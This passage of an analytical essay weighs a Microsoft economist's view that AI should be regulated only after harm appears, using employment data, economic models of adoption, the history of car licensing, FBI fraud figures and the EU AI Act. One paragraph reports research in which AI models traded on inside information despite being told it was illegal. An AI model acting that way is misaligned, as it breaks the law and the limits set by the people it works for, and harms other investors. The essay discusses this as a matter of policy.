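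He also warned that AI is not "magic dust", comparing it to running shoes, which do nothing for people who leave them in the cupboard. Many employees with a new Copilot licence used it only once in the first two weeks. He thought good leadership and training made much of the difference, and that AI would reach its full potential only when companies changed their processes around it. The field experiment partly supports him. The share of weeks in which people used Copilot ranged from 6 percent at one firm to 75 percent at another, and where people worked predicted their use better than the kind of work they did. But the researchers could not observe training or management, so could not confirm his explanation.

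Schwarz expected AI to change which companies lead their industries, as the internet had done. Companies that invested early in learning to use it would gain market share, and others would fail, as the video-rental chain Blockbuster did.

His main prediction about financial markets was that AI could help smaller businesses spread risk by selling shares to the public. Someone who owns a whole company has a lot to lose and may avoid risks that would be worth taking for society. Public investors can share those risks, but they need audits and analysts, which are too expensive for small businesses. If AI makes this work cheaper, perhaps even a landlord with 200 apartments could sell shares. AI would also make it easier for large companies to manage more lines of business, so he did not know whether the average public company would grow or shrink.

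Paula Tkac, the Atlanta Fed's director of research, asked how long AI would take to transform the economy, since new technologies can take up to 40 years. Schwarz said he could not predict that. He said that in 1950, a person who was asked the same question about computers could only have answered that the effects had begun and would keep growing for decades.

Several questions were about risk. Schwarz expected hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems present as fact, to become much rarer. He described an experiment in which Microsoft researchers had a model answer the same question ten times, choose the five best answers and combine them. This reduced errors significantly but took about ten times as much computing power. He again compared AI to the car, this time on reliability, saying that early cars needed an hour of repairs for every ten hours of driving.

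Schwarz proposed that companies hand a task to an AI agent, which acts on a user's behalf, only when they are certain that it will do the task better and more safely than an above-average person in that job. A company would have to test the system before relying on it, so Schwarz did favour companies taking precautions before harm occurred.

He also wanted people to monitor AI in high-risk work, but saw two difficulties. People lose skills they no longer practise, and they stop paying attention to a machine that almost never fails. Airlines deal with the first by keeping pilots trained. For the second, he pointed to airport security, where officials test screeners by trying to carry fake bombs past them.

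One questioner mentioned research in which AI models traded on inside information even though they had been told it was illegal. Schwarz compared such a model to a runner who accidentally steps on the grass, not one who takes performance-enhancing drugs. In his view, the model badly balances conflicting goals, such as making money and obeying the law. He thought AI was probably less prone to malicious behaviour than people. Even if he is right about the cause, the trade would still be illegal and other investors would lose money.

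Schwarz did not discuss AI legislation. His closest remark was about traders who spend heavily to react to news a few milliseconds before their rivals, a practice he considered useless to society. He noted that exchanges could end this race by executing trades at intervals, as the economist Eric Budish has proposed, but he thought the race mattered little to the economy.

### Jobs since 2023

The audience in Atlanta most wanted to know how AI was changing Microsoft's own demand for workers. Schwarz said its service department had cut costs significantly with AI and some of the staff had moved to other work. Microsoft could usually find a good use for people whose time AI freed, he said, but "obviously not 100 percent of the time". In Geneva, he had told workers not to worry too much, but in Atlanta he accepted that AI would leave some people without a place in their company.

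US employment figures since Schwarz spoke in Geneva give some grounds for worry. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, the month before his remarks, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, took these figures from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI and is backed by about two dozen companies and philanthropies, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). The US now has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The researchers wrote that this shortfall came from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

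They named AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed, and the gap would be smaller if the old trend was going to slow anyway. Job advertisements provide more direct evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. This comparison cannot isolate AI's effect either, because some of the industries that use it most, such as technology, also expanded unusually fast in the early 2020s.

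The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a US think tank, attributes much of young graduates' difficulties to a low hiring rate. EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that the information sector, which many consider especially exposed to AI, has lost jobs but employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates. Job losses there cannot explain much of the problem. But the low hiring rate could be partly an effect of AI, if employers expect it to do the work they used to give to beginners.

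The evidence from 2026 does not show that AI has caused mass unemployment, which partly supports Schwarz. People looking for a first office job have had more reason to worry than he suggested, although it is uncertain how much of their trouble comes from AI.

Forecasts differ even within Microsoft. In June 2026 its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reversed an earlier prediction and said AI would automate mundane tasks but not take over white-collar jobs within 18 months, as Okemwa (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*. Over a longer period, the consulting firm McKinsey's forecast for the whole economy is close to Schwarz's view, but it includes considerable hardship for some workers. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the US could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. About 11 million people may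 still have to leave declining occupations, and only about one in seven of them could move to a growing one with little or no retraining. More than 70 percent of the declining employment is among the lowest-paid 40 percent of the workforce.

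## Does waiting for harm make sense?

A rule can pass Schwarz's cost-benefit test before any harm appears, but only if lawmakers can predict the harm well enough. Suppose early rules for some use of AI would cost $5 million in lost benefits, and without them there is a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million, so rules that would prevent it are worth $5 million more than they cost.

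This assumes that lawmakers know what to prevent. If they have only a 30 percent chance of targeting the right problem, early rules save an expected $3 million but cost $5 million, so waiting is better by $2 million. This is the strongest argument for Schwarz's view that nobody can predict where the problems will be. The rules would break even if lawmakers had a 50 percent chance of being right.

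Even with poor foresight, regulating early can be better than waiting. If the possible loss were $10 billion, rules with a 30 percent chance of being right would save an expected $30 million, six times their cost. And if the whole loss comes at once, as it might when an AI system running a power grid fails, a law passed afterwards can't prevent any of it.

### Economic models of when to act

Since 2023, economists have built models of this choice. Most of these models are about how fast a society should adopt a risky technology, but they bear on Schwarz's advice because limiting adoption before any disaster means regulating before harm.

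Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage grows with its capabilities, and some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

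In their model, a sector should adopt the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη [Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ)].

The left side is the extra output the sector would gain now. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The terms in brackets are the future output of the old technology, which the sector would lose, and the lasting damage from the new one. δ is the size of that damage, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and gₙ and gₒ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies.

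Acemoglu and Lensman tried the model with a 20 percent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50 percent chance that a sector is stuck with the new technology. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8 percent. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, even the least risky sector should wait about 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because the possible damage also grows faster, while a short delay loses little compared with the long-run benefits. When the possible damage is small, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

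Companies left alone adopt the technology too quickly in this model, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this, but it would usually have to differ from sector to sector. The government could instead let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make the others wait. Both policies require the government to know roughly where the damage would be greatest, and Schwarz doubted that it could. Acemoglu and Lensman think it is reasonable to assume some such knowledge, but they warn that their conclusions depend on the model and that its parameters are highly uncertain.

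Their case for delay also assumes that society learns about the danger as time passes, however little it uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) showed that if people have to use AI to discover its harms, this generally favours faster adoption. The abstract of the final version, published in *Economic Policy* (Gans 2025), draws the same conclusion.

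His model has two periods. Suppose, for example, that a use of AI brings $10 million of benefits in each period, but there is a 40 percent chance that it is harmful and also causes $30 million of damage in each. The expected damage in the first period is $12 million, so adopting the AI then loses $2 million on average. But full adoption reveals whether the AI is harmful, and the government withdraws it if it is. There is a 60 percent chance that the AI is harmless and brings another $10 million in the second period, an expected gain of $6 million. Adoption is therefore worth $4 million overall, ignoring any discount for the delay. If the government could not withdraw the AI, the second period would bring another expected loss of $2 million, and full adoption would be a mistake.

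Letting people use AI and legislating later, much as Schwarz proposes, works well if use reveals the harm and the government can then stop it, but Schwarz did not state this condition. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, a government that is optimistic about AI should slow down, while a pessimistic one may still allow limited use to learn more about it. If laboratory tests can reveal the danger, there is no need to adopt AI to find it.

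Whether testing can reveal a harm before release depends on the kind of harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Testing before release works better for drugs and building materials, whose effects depend less on how people respond. Before releasing a model, a developer can also test whether it helps someone write malicious software. So even if Schwarz is right about harms that emerge from millions of people's behaviour, he may be wrong about dangerous abilities that a test could find.

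*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning, from scaling up and from waiting. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it bears less of the harm than society does or takes more of the gain. The regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

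Koh and Sanguanmoo's answer is a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as it learns more. Below the cap, the company pays no tax. A company that goes more slowly than the cap allows has a reason to be cautious, and since it is less cautious than society, society gains from the slower pace too. They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy that both has the best worst-case guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

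A speed limit, like the testing that Microsoft proposed, does not require lawmakers to foresee the exact form of the harm. But they still have to choose the limit, and the model does not provide a number. Koh and Sanguanmoo also partly support Schwarz. They consider the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, because "more powerful AI systems have not caused significant harm" and people have learned a great deal from further scaling.

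*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains why a period without harm may be poor evidence of safety. In its model, a company becomes slightly more confident each time it develops a technology further and nothing goes wrong. If the possible harm is rare and extreme, such as a pandemic or a market crash, the company can remain just confident enough to continue long after a regulator with the same information would have stopped. A government that waits for visible harm would see no reason to intervene during that time.

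Penalties after harm have a similar weakness. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that making developers pay for the damage they cause works perfectly if developers and society agree about the risks. In the earlier example, a developer who puts the chance of a $1 billion loss at 1 percent expects to pay $10 million, and would not release a product that earns $5 million. A developer who puts the chance at 0.1 percent expects to pay $1 million, and would release the product.

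Limited liability adds to the problem. A company with $100 million cannot pay for $1 billion of damage, so even if it accepts the 1 percent estimate, it expects to lose only $1 million. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a two-stage policy when uncertainty is high. The regulator first limits a product to a small group of users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw it. The researchers point to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary example. The policy resembles the licences that Microsoft proposed in 2023. It lets the regulator learn from real use, as Schwarz wanted, without exposing everyone at once. If even a limited release cannot be undone, the policy does not help, and the regulator has to allow or forbid the product at the start.

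### The precautionary principle

The main alternative to Schwarz's rule is the precautionary principle. In the version given in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone prevention when significant harm is possible and delay could have irreversible consequences. The paper applies this principle to the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, and argues that international law already obliges states to reduce that risk.

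Their argument does not require extinction to be likely, and they acknowledge that most experts who warn about it call the risk unclear, not high. But Schwarz's method of learning from a first harm cannot work if nobody survives that harm, so waiting for harm before regulating extinction risk amounts to deciding never to regulate it.

Critics reply that delaying AI can also kill people. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, argues in *Regulating AI* that regulators should count the cancer deaths from slower drug discovery and the road accidents from later self-driving cars. He prefers cost-benefit analysis and wants regulators to compare AI with fallible people instead of with perfection. The benefits he lists are much larger than the time savings Microsoft measured in offices, though several are still forecasts.

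Furman describes the precautionary principle as delaying AI until it is "proven absolutely safe". No useful technology could meet that standard, and it is much stricter than the rule Druzin and colleagues state. Their rule is harder to dismiss, but it leaves open how likely a catastrophe must be and how much a government should give up to prevent it. Without some limit, a government could use almost any speculative danger to justify nearly any restriction.

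Schwarz's own test can lead to precaution, so the two approaches are closer than this dispute suggests. The government in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adds up expected benefits and damage, with no special dislike of risk, and still delays adoption because some damage is irreversible. The real disagreement is over cases where nobody has a credible probability to use in the test.

Regulating only after harm occurs can also discourage innovation, because companies may hold back when they do not know what they will have to pay for. Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent when companies faced a possible extension of product liability.

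### Cars and driver's licences

Schwarz's history of the driver's licence is roughly right for the United States. Massachusetts and Missouri began to require licences in 1903. Motor vehicles killed 26 people in the country in 1899 and 79 in 1902, which fits his "many dozens". But Paris began to test drivers in 1893, when the city had very few cars. Schwarz thought lawmakers would get the rules completely wrong in a situation close to that one, yet testing drivers later became normal around the world.

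Waiting for harm before regulating can allow more of it, and offers no assurance that a government will respond once harm appears. In Britain, drivers needed a licence from 1904 but could buy one without taking a test. Harm had been visible for decades before Parliament made tests compulsory in 1935, after a year in which road accidents killed more than 7,300 people. Deaths fell to about 6,500 in 1935, although a new 30-mile-an-hour limit in towns probably contributed.

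Britain's earlier "red flag" law is better evidence for Schwarz. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the law for heavy steam engines, but it later covered light cars too. Parliament dropped the national flag requirement in 1878 but still required someone to walk ahead, and it didn't exempt light vehicles from these rules until 1896. However, steam engines were already damaging roads and frightening horses in 1865, so the law was partly a response to visible harm. Its worst fault was that Parliament took 31 years to adapt it to light vehicles.

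Car accidents resemble some AI harms more than others. Online fraud, like car crashes, consists of many separate losses that a government can count and study, and victims sometimes recover their money. A manipulated election, by contrast, affects a whole country at once and is very hard to run again. A death in a car crash is as irreversible as any harm from AI, but society can still change the rules before most such deaths occur.

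AI also spreads much faster than cars did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, Gans notes, while Britain took three decades to go from requiring driving licences to requiring driving tests. Some uses of AI may be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even if they clearly harmed learning. Once anyone can download a model, a government cannot recall every copy. A delay that was tolerable with cars could therefore leave lawmakers with far fewer options for regulating AI.

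### Whether AI has passed Schwarz's threshold

AI fraud passed Schwarz's thousand-dollar minimum long ago. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is about $40,000 per complaint, almost twice the average for all complaints. The report was the first in its annual series with a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

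The true figure could be higher, because victims often cannot tell that a voice or message is fake, and many never report a crime. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI has acknowledged its AI figures may be too low. Investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion in 2025, of which the FBI linked $632 million to AI. But some of the criminals would have stolen the money without AI, so $893 million does not measure the extra harm AI caused. It is also only about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion in losses people reported to the center that year.

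Lawmakers now have harm to study, but any rule would still have to pass the cost-benefit test. A rule that prevented a tenth of the reported AI losses would save about $89 million a year. A narrow duty on companies that sell voice-cloning tools might cost less than that, while a rule that slowed the general use of AI could easily cost more. Enforcing existing law, as Khan promised to do, may be part of the answer.

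Elections, Schwarz's other example, provide weaker evidence. Within three weeks of the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices, and it later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. A state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. The commission acted quickly after the harm, but its response depended on an existing law.

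It is unclear how many people the calls kept from voting, so the harm is hard to trace, as Marcus warned. Unlike a fraud victim, who can report how much money is missing, a voter may never know that a fake message changed their mind. If Schwarz requires proof that AI changed the result of an election, manipulation may be common without ever meeting his threshold. If attempted manipulation is enough, AI had already met the threshold by early 2024.

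### Two kinds of rule in the European Union

The European Union has recently tried both approaches in one law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties in advance for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use for hiring or for running critical infrastructure. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

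The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. People had already used such tools against real victims, and lawmakers could describe the harm precisely. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. It took effect within about four months of the amendment, before the broader duties did.

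This comparison favours Schwarz on the quality of lawmaking. Banning a known abuse is easier than writing general duties for systems with many possible uses, and companies are now preparing for requirements whose start date has already moved once. But the postponement does not show that the high-risk duties are wrong. They have not yet taken effect, so nobody can measure their results.

The ban also came too late for people whose images were already circulating, because copies can remain online after an app disappears. The EU was able to act quickly partly because the AI Act already had a list of prohibited practices, with penalties and authorities to enforce it, so lawmakers only had to add an item.
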